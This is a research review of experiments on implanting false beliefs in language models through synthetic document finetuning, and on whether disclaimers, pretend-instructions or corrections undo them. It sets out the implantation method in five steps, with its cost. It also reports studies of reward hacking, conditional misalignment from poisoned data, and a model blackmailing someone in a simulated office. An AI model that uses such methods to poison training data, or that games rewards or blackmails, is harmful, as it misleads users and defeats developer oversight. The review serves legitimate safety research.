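To test a warning about a false claim that a model has already learned, researchers need to know what the claim is and how firmly the model learned it. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted the claims themselves. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that present the same claim as true. They typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, in formats such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with one claim per model.

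The researchers call the strength of the result belief depth. Its three parts are generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it), robustness (whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model's vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements). To test generality, for example, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which should be higher if cakes bake at 450°F.

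The 24 false claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | None, because the model's training data ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Contradicts the training data, but could easily have happened |
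| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Sounds plausible, but is technically wrong |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | Contradicts basic science |

*The grades of plausibility used by Slocum and colleagues.*

Claims in the first grade are the weakest evidence of implanted belief. The researchers chose real events that were surprising, so the model often rated the false version, in which the event didn't happen, as likely even before finetuning. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions was a good predictor of how well the implanting worked.

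Finetuned models used most of the claims in related tasks, but they used the egregious ones less reliably. Generating the same number of documents from a wider range of prompts made the model apply the claim much more often in indirect tests, but hardly changed its answers to direct questions.

To examine the model's internal representations, the researchers trained a classifier to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. For most implanted claims, it labelled the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. A stricter classifier, also trained on other implanted claims, picked out most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Picking out a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The stricter classifier seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked, and the synthetic documents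 used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

### Challenging a learned claim

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether prompts could make the finetuned models reject the false claims they had learned. One prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompt reduced belief only slightly, except for some egregious claims. When the researchers showed a model a text containing the claim and asked what was false in it, the model usually missed the claim unless it was among the least plausible.

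In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The finetuned models mostly kept asserting the claim, and often defended it with details from the synthetic documents.

The warning about finetuning doesn't identify the claim, so to act on it, a model would have to work out which of its beliefs came from the finetuning. The models were poor at this. With the standard training method, they could rarely name the implanted claim when asked what false information they had recently learned. With a cruder version that left out the web pages, they named it more often, but at about the same rate whether the researchers told them the information was false or true. The claim was prominent in their answers, but they hadn't recognised it as false. Giving a finetuned model a full description of synthetic document finetuning in its prompt didn't weaken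 its belief either.

So we can't conclude that a specific warning, such as "cakes do not bake at 450°F", would fail as badly. The debate comes closest to testing one, since the opponent addressed the claim itself. But the opponent only argued, whereas a developer's prompt could state the correct temperature and tell the model to use it.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in implanted claims. The researchers implanted six in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and tried several ways of making it reason for longer, from asking for 30 separate steps to forcing a set number of reasoning tokens. In one answer, the model gave 350°F as the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. It switched between the implanted claim and the truth while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious claims and away from it for more plausible ones.

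The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. Newer models can reason productively for far longer, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that future training might teach models to question their own beliefs. But across several model families, belief stayed the same or became stronger as model size increased.

A correction may fix a model's answer to a direct question without undoing everything that followed from the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and found that truthful correction restored the fact but not the decisions based on it. They also trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the role of arson in the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some of these models no longer gave the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for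 arson.

### Claims that come only from the prompt

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the same false claims in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of an unmodified model. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions for each claim and kept the best. This worked well on the tests of generality, where the model used the claim in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it. The standard classifier also labelled most of the prompted claims as true.

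The prompted and finetuned models differed when the researchers challenged the claims. The prompted model's belief fell sharply when the researchers suggested in the prompt that it had learned something false, and it often gave up the claim in debate. We would expect this if the model still had its original knowledge. Its weights hadn't changed, so when told to answer according to what it "actually" believes, it could go back to 350°F. The same instruction led the finetuned model back to 450°F.

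This also helps explain the mixed results for warnings about a passage in the prompt. Llama had already learned how hot an oven should be, but none of the models in the media literacy test could have learned the budget of an invented agency, and they repeated the unreliable source unless a better one was available. A warning probably works best when the model has another answer to give, from its weights or from elsewhere in the prompt. If so, developers should supply the correct information along with the warning when they can.

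### Chatbots and debunked stories

Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), journalists at the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, tested whether commercial chatbots repeat false stories that fact-checkers have already debunked. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude about seven false narratives. CivilNet's fact-checkers had exposed fake videos in which rock stars criticised Armenia's prime minister. Months later, 11 of 24 answers to a neutral question confirmed that internationally known artists had criticised him.

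The chatbots did far better on the other stories. CivilNet collected 504 answers, a third of them to neutral questions, and classed 12 of the neutral ones (7.2%) as propaganda. Eleven of those 12 concerned the rock stars, which leaves one in about 144 for the other six narratives. Leading questions, which assumed that the false story was true, produced slightly less propaganda (4.2%), perhaps because a false premise is easier to spot. The rate rose to 53.3% when the prompt asked the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for the story, though a chatbot that writes propaganda on request doesn't necessarily treat it as true.

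Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles about them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

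None of these tests can show whether a chatbot read a warning and ignored it. The fact check may have appeared too late for the chatbot's training data, or the chatbot's search may have returned the false story and not the correction. The chatbot may also have invented the answer. In the Armenian test, some answers didn't mention the fake videos but named other artists, for whom CivilNet could find no such criticism. Full Fact's comparison of answers before and after its articles has the same problem, because a published correction may not have reached the chatbot.

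The good results are just as hard to interpret. A chatbot may reject a false story because it retrieved a fact check, because of the story's source, or because the story is implausible. To separate these explanations, testers would need to know which pages the chatbot retrieved. They could also put the false story in the prompt, with and without the fact check, and compare the answers.

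## Warnings written into training documents

Developers train language models on web text that includes false stories with corrections attached. To test whether a correction has any effect in training, researchers need a claim that the model would believe if it were trained on the same documents without the correction. They can create one with synthetic document finetuning.

### How to implant a false claim

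Slocum and colleagues implanted each claim in five steps:

1. They started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the lighthouse at Port Ellery, it might cover the cause of the fire, the keeper's account and the building of a new tower.
2. A language model listed types of document that could mention the claim, and then thought of specific documents of each type.
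3. The language model wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of each document and mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture with the usual next-token loss, but left the tag out of the loss.

The usual 40,000 documents for each claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

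Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model often brought up the claim where it didn't belong. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, it used Relyvrio as its example. Adding the tag and the web pages reduces this side effect because the model can learn to produce the claim after the tag without producing it everywhere else.

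The researchers also tested which features of the documents mattered. Belief became stronger when they revised the documents to state the claim more directly and to agree with the original description. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing. This is somewhat surprising, because *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that models can learn to make more use of text tagged as useful.

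### A disclaimer on every document

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to all the synthetic documents for a claim and trained new models on them. They tried several versions of the warnings, and also put warnings in machine-written chats in which an assistant repeats the claim.

| Warning | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short disclaimer above each document | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
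| Disclaimer that also identified the false parts | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
| More conspicuous disclaimer | Weaker belief | No effect |
| Disclaimer in each chat | Weaker belief | No effect |
| Instruction to pretend, above each document | No belief | Weaker belief, mainly on one test |
| Instruction to pretend, at the start of each chat | No belief | No belief |

*Results of the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Egregious claims are the least plausible of their four grades.*

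The short disclaimer described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data", intended to make models believe something false, but didn't identify the false parts. The second version added a summary of the invented world and identified the false parts. It also did little to weaken belief in the plausible claims, so vagueness doesn't explain the failure.

The researchers also tried a disclaimer that was harder to overlook, which described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan", but it worked no better on the plausible claims. The models could easily find the ordinary disclaimer in context, so it was not hard to notice either.

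The researchers used the chats to test whether a model is more critical of a conversation than of a document. In one chat, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for sources on baking temperatures, and the assistant calls 450°F the professional standard. The warning came at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Placing it in the user's message weakened belief in egregious claims slightly more, but neither placement affected belief in plausible ones.

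The disclaimers may have worked as warnings when a claim conflicted with what the model had already learned, or they may have been a distraction that made training less effective. Egregious claims are harder to implant, so anything that weakens training is likely to affect them most. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any disclaimers. When they trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, plausible claims took hold as well as before, but belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. Testing a neutral notice of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

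Teaching the model about synthetic document finetuning didn't protect it either. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before they implanted a claim, and the model believed the claim as strongly as usual.

### Telling the model to pretend

A warning did work when Slocum and colleagues put it in a system prompt at the start of each training chat. The prompt described the invented world, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true while talking to the user. The assistant then repeated the claim as before. When the researchers tested the finetuned model without this prompt, it didn't believe the claim, however plausible it was.

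The same instruction was less effective when placed above documents. It prevented the model from believing egregious claims, but for the other claims it helped mainly on Context Comparison, a test in which the model reads full accounts of the true and false versions and decides which is more likely.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays that role rather than what it says as itself. They didn't test this directly. A related possibility is that the model learned to repeat the claim only when told to pretend. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect for behaviour. When training examples show an unwanted trait, a prompt that asks for the trait during training can make the model less likely to show it once the prompt is removed. The paper suggests that the model may learn to express the trait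 only when some trigger is present. Researchers could test whether the same is true of false claims by restoring the instruction to pretend after training, or by trying a differently worded one.

The chat experiments also don't show which part of the system prompt was responsible. It contained the whole description of the invented world, so the model could have copied the details from there and stored less of them in its weights. A description of the claim isn't enough by itself, at least for documents, because the disclaimer with a summary failed. But a fair comparison for the chats would use a system prompt that gives the same description, labels it as false, and doesn't tell the model to pretend.

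The exception has limited use for ordinary training data. A developer who writes the training chats can add an instruction to pretend, but on a web page the instruction would sit above a document, where it worked only partly.

### Fictional labels on a smaller model

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) ran an independent test on Qwen3-8B, an open model about a ninth the size of the Llama model that Slocum and colleagues used. Penman credits Mayne and colleagues (2026) with the term Negation Neglect, which describes a finetuned model's tendency to treat claims as true even when they come from documents marked as false or fictional.

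The test had four scenarios. In one, about 10,000 documents report that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In another, about as many describe an invented dentist in Portland. The other two scenarios covered 24 invented novelists and a mixture of 50 other invented subjects, with a separate adapter for each subject. Each of these subjects had only six short documents, a paragraph and five paraphrases of it. Penman trained on the documents unchanged, and again with text before and after each one saying that its contents were untrue.

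| Scenario | Documents per subject | Resisted, with labels | Resisted, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | About 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Invented dentist | About 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Invented novelists | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixed invented subjects | 6 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

*Share of answers that resisted the claim, from Penman.*

A language model judged the answers to questions about each claim. An answer counts as "resisted" if it is coherent and treats the content as false. It counts as "absorbed" if it asserts the claim or builds on it, for example by making up opening hours for the dentist's practice. Incoherent answers form a separate category. For Sheeran and the dentist, the score is an average over the last 13 of 132 checks during training, so it doesn't depend on any single check.

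The labels had very little effect. Averaged over the four scenarios, models resisted the claim in about 9% of answers with labels and 15% without. That doesn't establish that labels backfire, because the whole difference comes from the dentist scenario, which covers only one invented dentist and has a reported uncertainty of ±0.20 on its unlabelled score. For the mixed subjects, labels seem to have helped slightly, since the difference of 0.05 is larger than the uncertainty of 0.02 on each score.

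A low resistance score for an invented subject isn't necessarily the result of training. When asked about a novelist who doesn't exist, a model that hasn't been trained on the documents may make up a career, and the judge could count that as absorbing the claim. Penman gives no resistance scores for the original Qwen3-8B, so it isn't clear how much of the problem existed before this training. The evidence that training had an effect is better for Sheeran and the dentist, because Penman tracked those answers throughout training. With and without labels, the answers began roughly neutral and moved towards belief as the models saw more documents.

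Penman's own training method, Goggles, raised resistance to between 0.76 and 0.94 on the same four scenarios without any labels in the documents. High scores are therefore possible on this test, so the questions don't force a model to accept the claim.

The Sheeran result seems to conflict with the finding that disclaimers weaken belief in egregious claims. A pop star winning an Olympic sprint is extremely implausible, yet labelling the claim as false made no difference. An 8-billion-parameter model may have less reliable knowledge of who won the race. Or the claim may be closer to the "before the knowledge cutoff" grade than to the egregious one, since it contradicts a recorded result rather than a law of physics. Testing both sets of claims on both models would show whether the model or the claim explains the difference.

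### Does the form of the denial matter?

In a small experiment described on an online forum, someone finetuned a model on false documents with different framings of roughly equal length. A bare statement that the document was false had little effect on the model's belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the framing attributed the document to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who said the claim was false. The idea was that a model has seen many novels and many experts correcting mistakes, but few documents that begin with a statement that they are false.

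The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation because it used only one claim. The model could have learned to disbelieve that claim from the wording of the framing, without learning to apply denials to documents. When a reader pointed this out, the experimenter agreed that this was largely what had happened. Any mention of athletics or medals in the framing seemed to make a large difference. A better test would use many claims and keep the details of each claim out of the framing.

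If a framing does need to mention the details, it may work as a negated sentence might, by connecting the denial directly to the event. A model would plausibly learn the denial better from "The lighthouse at Port Ellery did not burn down in 1911" than from a disclaimer followed by an ordinary report of the fire. But neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman tested this, since all their warnings were separate from the sentences they denied.

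The closest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's Australian bushfire experiments, in which they changed the wording of the claim itself. Police had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose, and had taken legal action against 183 people in total. The false posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired each number with each wording, trained small models on them, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

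| Wording in the training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests, with 24 | Answers asserting arson arrests, with 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

*Calculated from the percentages reported by Tian and Rizoiu.*

The models learned the difference between a charge and an arrest from a few words inside the sentence. Correcting the text had a similar benefit when Tian and Rizoiu trained models on real posts. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but those trained on corrected versions did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on unrelated text in 1 of 36. The models trained on corrected posts still made mistakes, and several of their answers said police had charged 14 people instead of 24.

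This supports rewriting a false sentence rather than leaving it intact with a warning, but it doesn't show that models learn negation well. The corrected passages replaced "arrested" with something true, so the models had a positive statement to learn. A direct test would be to train one model on documents saying that the lighthouse did not burn down and another on documents that report the fire beneath a disclaimer, then ask both models about the fire.

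### How far the results reach

The evidence that disclaimers fail in training comes from few models, but researchers have implanted false claims without disclaimers in many more. Slocum and colleagues did so in several families of open models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and in the GPT-4.1 series through synthetic chats. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports six separate runs on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In every run, a classifier trained on the models' internal vectors gave the implanted claim a higher probability of being true after finetuning, with the increase ranging from 0.05 to 0.54.

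*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also reports that finetuning on false documents made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart, so apparent belief in the claim might be part of a wider loss of accuracy. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average probability for true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. But a general loss of accuracy can't account for the 0.38 rise in the probability of the false baking claim, because the average for obviously false statements rose by no more than 0.02.

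The basic technique is reliable, but the tests of disclaimers come mainly from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B, which date from 2025 or earlier and are not close to the current frontier. Larger models hold implanted claims at least as firmly, but that finding comes from documents without disclaimers, so it doesn't show whether disclaimers work better in larger models. A stronger model might be better at connecting a warning to the text below it, even during training.

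A more serious objection is that this kind of finetuning differs from ordinary training. Half of the documents in the standard mixture concern a single false claim. On the web, a debunked story would be a tiny share of the text, and other pages would contradict it. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A disclaimer that can't overcome 40,000 repetitions might still reduce belief near that threshold, but they don't report testing disclaimers with so few documents.

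Penman's shorter scenarios show that labels can fail with only six documents, so quantity doesn't fully explain the failure. These scenarios still differ greatly from ordinary training, because each adapter learned about one subject, at a learning rate ten times higher than in the longer scenarios. The bushfire experiment had a more realistic mixture. Its 100 passages included false posts that made up less than 2% of the training text, and the models still learned the story. But those posts had no warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would have helped.

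The use of adapters is less of a problem. Slocum and colleagues and Penman both trained LoRA adapters, but their limited capacity is unlikely to explain why a model would learn a claim without learning that it is fictional. Goggles produces an ordinary adapter of the same size as the one in Penman's baseline runs, and with that adapter the model can both recall the content and treat it as fictional. Slocum and colleagues could even implant claims with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, if they trained it for ten passes through the documents instead of one. Tian and Rizoiu updated all the weights in some of their experiments with false capitals, but again without warnings, so it remains possible that full training would change the effect of disclaimers. Adapter capacity isn't a good reason to expect this, though.

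There is also some doubt about how much a model's "belief" controls its behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used the same technique to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. About 56,000 documents presented it as a way to help developers find and fix such flaws. The finetuned model endorsed this view when questioned, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

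Jose and Stastny then rewarded the model for solving coding problems that it could cheat on. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone in a simulated office. If the model treated cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat should not have had this effect. But the models trained on the documents became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that weren't. A line in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

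Jose and Stastny attribute the failure to an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour, which the documents didn't override. In a separate run, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did affect what the model learned later. The documents concerned a value judgment, not a fact like the date of a fire, so the result may not carry over to the claims in the disclaimer experiments, but it does show that a model can pass the usual tests of belief without that belief guiding its later learning as intended. Those tests are good evidence of how a model will answer questions after reading disclaimed documents, but weaker evidence of how it will respond to further training.

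## Why gradient training may keep the claim and drop the warning

A model can recognise a disclaimed document as false when it reads one, and still believe the claim after finetuning on thousands like it. A likely reason is that the training never requires the model to use the disclaimer when it answers a question. The argument has four steps:

1. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the claim's words after the warning.
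2. The documents never show what to predict about the claim when there is no warning, so the loss doesn't constrain it.
3. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the documents equally well. With some, the model makes the claim everywhere. With others, it makes the claim only after a warning.
4. The inductive bias of the training method, its tendency to prefer some of these solutions to others, determines the result, and it favours making the claim everywhere.

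The first three steps follow almost directly from the loss formula. One complication is that if the loss covers the warning as well, the model also learns to write "The following report is false" at the top of a report about Port Ellery. It can learn this without changing its answer to a question about the lighthouse, because the question isn't the top of a report. Penman put labels at both the top and the end, and they still had very little effect, even though a warning at the end seems better placed because the model then learns to follow the claim with a denial.

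The claim about inductive bias is different, because it needs experimental support.

### Reading and training generalise differently

Some of that support comes from experiments that didn't involve warnings. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares putting training documents in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with finetuning the model on the same documents. One set of documents described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model the description and asked it to choose among four names.

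The model was almost always right when the documents were in the prompt, but after finetuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. Whatever description the question contained, the model tended to choose names it had learned to write after other descriptions. Finetuning seems to have made those names more likely in general, without tying them closely enough to the right context.

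The researchers also tested simple logic with nonsense words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. It did better than chance after finetuning, and much better when the statements were in its prompt. Applying a disclaimer requires a similar step, since the reader has to combine "The following report is false" with "The lighthouse burned down in 1911". When both sentences are in the prompt, attention can combine them as the model answers. During training, the model can learn to predict both without concluding that the claim about the lighthouse is false.

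The gap isn't always large. On 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of categories, reading had only a moderate advantage over finetuning alone, which produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other articles supported the same conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, although other researchers have found the failure to reverse facts in several.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Finetuning worked better than in-context learning when the test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings. Finetuning on disclaimed documents could similarly make a model very good at predicting what follows a disclaimer, but this may not help it answer a user's question, which doesn't come with one.

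Finetuned models can reach conclusions that no training document states. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities. Such a model can sometimes work out that City 12345 is Tokyo, for example, and answer questions about it. Yet a model may not learn that the Port Ellery report is false, even though the document includes an explicit warning. A plausible reason is that knowing the city helps the model predict every distance, whereas knowing that the report is false does little to help it predict the report's next word.

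### A toy model

A model with two numbers shows how training could split what it learns between the claim and the warning. It is an illustration, not a finding about real networks. Let the claim's logit be $z$, measured against a single alternative, and let $p$ be its probability:

$$z = a + b\,w, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is 1 when the warning is present and 0 when it is absent. The number $a$ is the claim's score without a warning, and $b$ is the amount that the warning adds. Every training document has the warning, so $w = 1$ throughout, and the gradients are equal:

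$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

Gradient descent therefore raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Suppose training stops when the logit reaches 4, which gives the claim a probability of 0.98 after the warning. Any pair with $a + b = 4$ would give this logit, including $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, which would make the claim very unlikely without the warning. But a model that starts from $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ ends at $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. Its logit without the warning is 2, so it still gives the claim a probability of 0.88.

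From any starting values $a_0$ and $b_0$, the final score without the warning is

$$a = \frac{4 + a_0 - b_0}{2}$$

| Starting situation | Start ($a$, $b$) | End ($a$, $b$) | Probability without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim, warning has no effect at first | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0.88 |
| Implausible claim, warning has no effect at first | −4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0.50 |
| Plausible claim, warning makes it less likely at first | 0, −4 | 4, 0 | 0.98 |
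| Implausible claim, instruction already makes the model repeat it | −4, 8 | −4, 8 | 0.02 |

*Results of the toy model when training stops at a logit of 4.*

Without warnings in training, $a$ would have to reach 4 by itself, and the probability would be 0.98 for both kinds of claim. The warning therefore lowers the probability to 0.88 for a plausible claim and 0.50 for an implausible one. This resembles the finding that disclaimers weaken belief mainly in egregious claims.

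In the third row, the warning initially leads the model to assign a lower probability to the claim's words, so training has to change the model more. The model ends up assigning the claim the same probability as it would have if there had been no warning.

The match with egregious claims isn't strong confirmation, because the disclaimers may only have been a distraction that slowed learning. Initial plausibility matters even without disclaimers. In most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold ($r^2$ near 0.6). The toy model can't produce this pattern, because without warnings it always reaches 4.

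Asking the question with the disclaimer put back above it would help separate these explanations. In the toy model, this raises the probability of the implausible claim from 0.50 to 0.98. If the disclaimer had only slowed learning, restoring it shouldn't strengthen the model's belief. The test would also need a model finetuned without disclaimers, because a model may treat a disclaimer above a question as a reason for doubt.

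The increase is split equally between $a$ and $b$ because the warning is coded as 1. If the warning has strength $s$, so that $z = a + b\,s\,w$, the share of the increase that goes to $a$ is $1/(1+s^2)$. That share is half when $s = 1$, 90% when $s = 1/3$ and 10% when $s = 3$. The toy model explains how training could neglect a warning, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

Wang and colleagues found something like a large share for $a$ in a real model. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA adapters on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, then measured the vector that an adapter in a single layer added at each token. They compared the vectors at 20 tokens from a training example with those at 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly always lay along the same line. On most tasks, training a single fixed vector worked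 as well as training an adapter.

But a fixed vector can affect different prompts differently. In one task, the model had to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding the same vector to every prompt produced this behavior, apparently because the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to. So even if finetuning on disclaimed documents adds a fixed vector, the model could in principle still respond to the disclaimer. The tasks also didn't involve false claims or warnings.

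### What examples without the warning would change

Suppose the toy training set also contains documents that have no warning and report that the lighthouse is still standing, and that these documents give the claim a target logit of −4. The model now has to satisfy both $a = -4$ and $a + b = 4$. The only solution is $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, so the inductive bias no longer decides the outcome. Without the warning, the claim now has a probability of 0.02.

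The added examples have to concern the claim, since a web page about football gives the model no reason to doubt that cakes bake at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues put a tag, which is like a meaningless warning, on their synthetic documents and mixed in ordinary web pages without it. The model still believed the claim when a question called for it.

Finetuning with contrasting examples can make a model's harmful behaviour depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

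In another test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Training on the code alone makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. When 10% of the mixture was helpful conversation, misbehaviour on the usual questions stayed below 0.4%, but it reached 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. A small share of contrasting examples therefore confined most of the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the code.

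A contrast can also make an instruction in the training data more effective. Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted trait only during training. In one of two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time on other questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French.

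But the condition a model learns may not be the one the developer meant. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with the opposite meaning could bring back behaviour that a training instruction had confined. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented marker word for a "quarantine" mode. The behaviour depended more on the marker than on its meaning, and the model often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was negated, although this varied widely between training runs. In the toy model, $w$ may represent the presence of certain words rather than the falsity of a passage. If so, a model that repeats a claim after "This report is fictional" might also repeat it after "This report is not fictional".

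### Is the warning too small a part of the text?

Penman suggests that a warning may have little effect on finetuned models because it has so few tokens compared with the document. The short disclaimer that Slocum and colleagues used is 16 words long, and their documents average about 500 tokens, so it makes up only 3% or 4% of the text. If so, warnings should work better when they are longer or when the documents are shorter.

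The evidence is mostly against the idea that warnings fail because they are too short. Slocum and colleagues tried a longer disclaimer that summarised the invented world and identified the false parts, but got no better results on plausible claims. Penman put labels before and after one-paragraph documents about invented novelists, and the labels made no difference. If they were about as long as the 66-word label Penman quotes from the longer Ed Sheeran documents, they must have made up a large part of each text.

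Short instructions can also have large effects. Tan and colleagues finetuned models on thousands of examples of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the start of each example almost eliminated misbehaviour in unrelated conversations. In ordinary instruction tuning, such an instruction isn't part of the loss.

The content of an instruction matters much more than its length. One effective prompt told the model that its code "often has a subtle error of some sort". A similar prompt, which only mentioned that users often ask for code, didn't work. In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when they changed just one word, "Behave", to "Respond".

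These results don't rule out a weaker version of Penman's suggestion, in which a warning of any length has little influence on how the model predicts the claim's words (a small $s$ in the toy model). To test the original version, researchers could repeat a short warning before every sentence of a document and compare the effect with that of adding the same amount of neutral text. If belief stayed the same however often the warning appeared, token share would not be the explanation.

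### Is the solution that respects the warning unstable?

Penman also reports an explanation from the work that named Negation Neglect. On this account, the model can learn the documents' content and treat it as false, but this solution lies in an "unstable basin" that the model eventually leaves with further finetuning.

The toy model can show how this might happen, but only if we add weight decay, which developers often use. Once $a + b = 4$, the solutions $a = 2$, $b = 2$ and $a = -4$, $b = 8$ fit the training data equally well. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step and so favours a small value of $a^2 + b^2$, which is 8 for the first solution and 80 for the second. It would gradually move the model from the second solution towards the first, and the probability of the claim without the warning would rise from 0.02 to about 0.88. The training loss would barely change, so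 a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on simple tasks, such as linear regression, switch during training between a solution that works on new tasks and one that fits only the tasks in the training data. The parallel with claims and warnings is loose, because neither solution involves deciding whether a text is true.

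If the instability explanation is right, a model should first treat the claim as false, then shift to treating it as true as training continues. Penman's baseline models did drift towards treating the claim as true, but they started out roughly neutral, so the drift could simply be the models learning the claim. It doesn't show that they ever reached a solution consistent with the labels.

Penman's own training method provides some evidence that solutions of this kind can be stable. Models trained with it treated the Sheeran and dentist stories as fictional throughout 656 steps of training, and Penman reports that this resistance survived further finetuning towards the claim. However, the method changes the gradients directly, so it may lead to a different solution from one a model could reach by learning from the labels.

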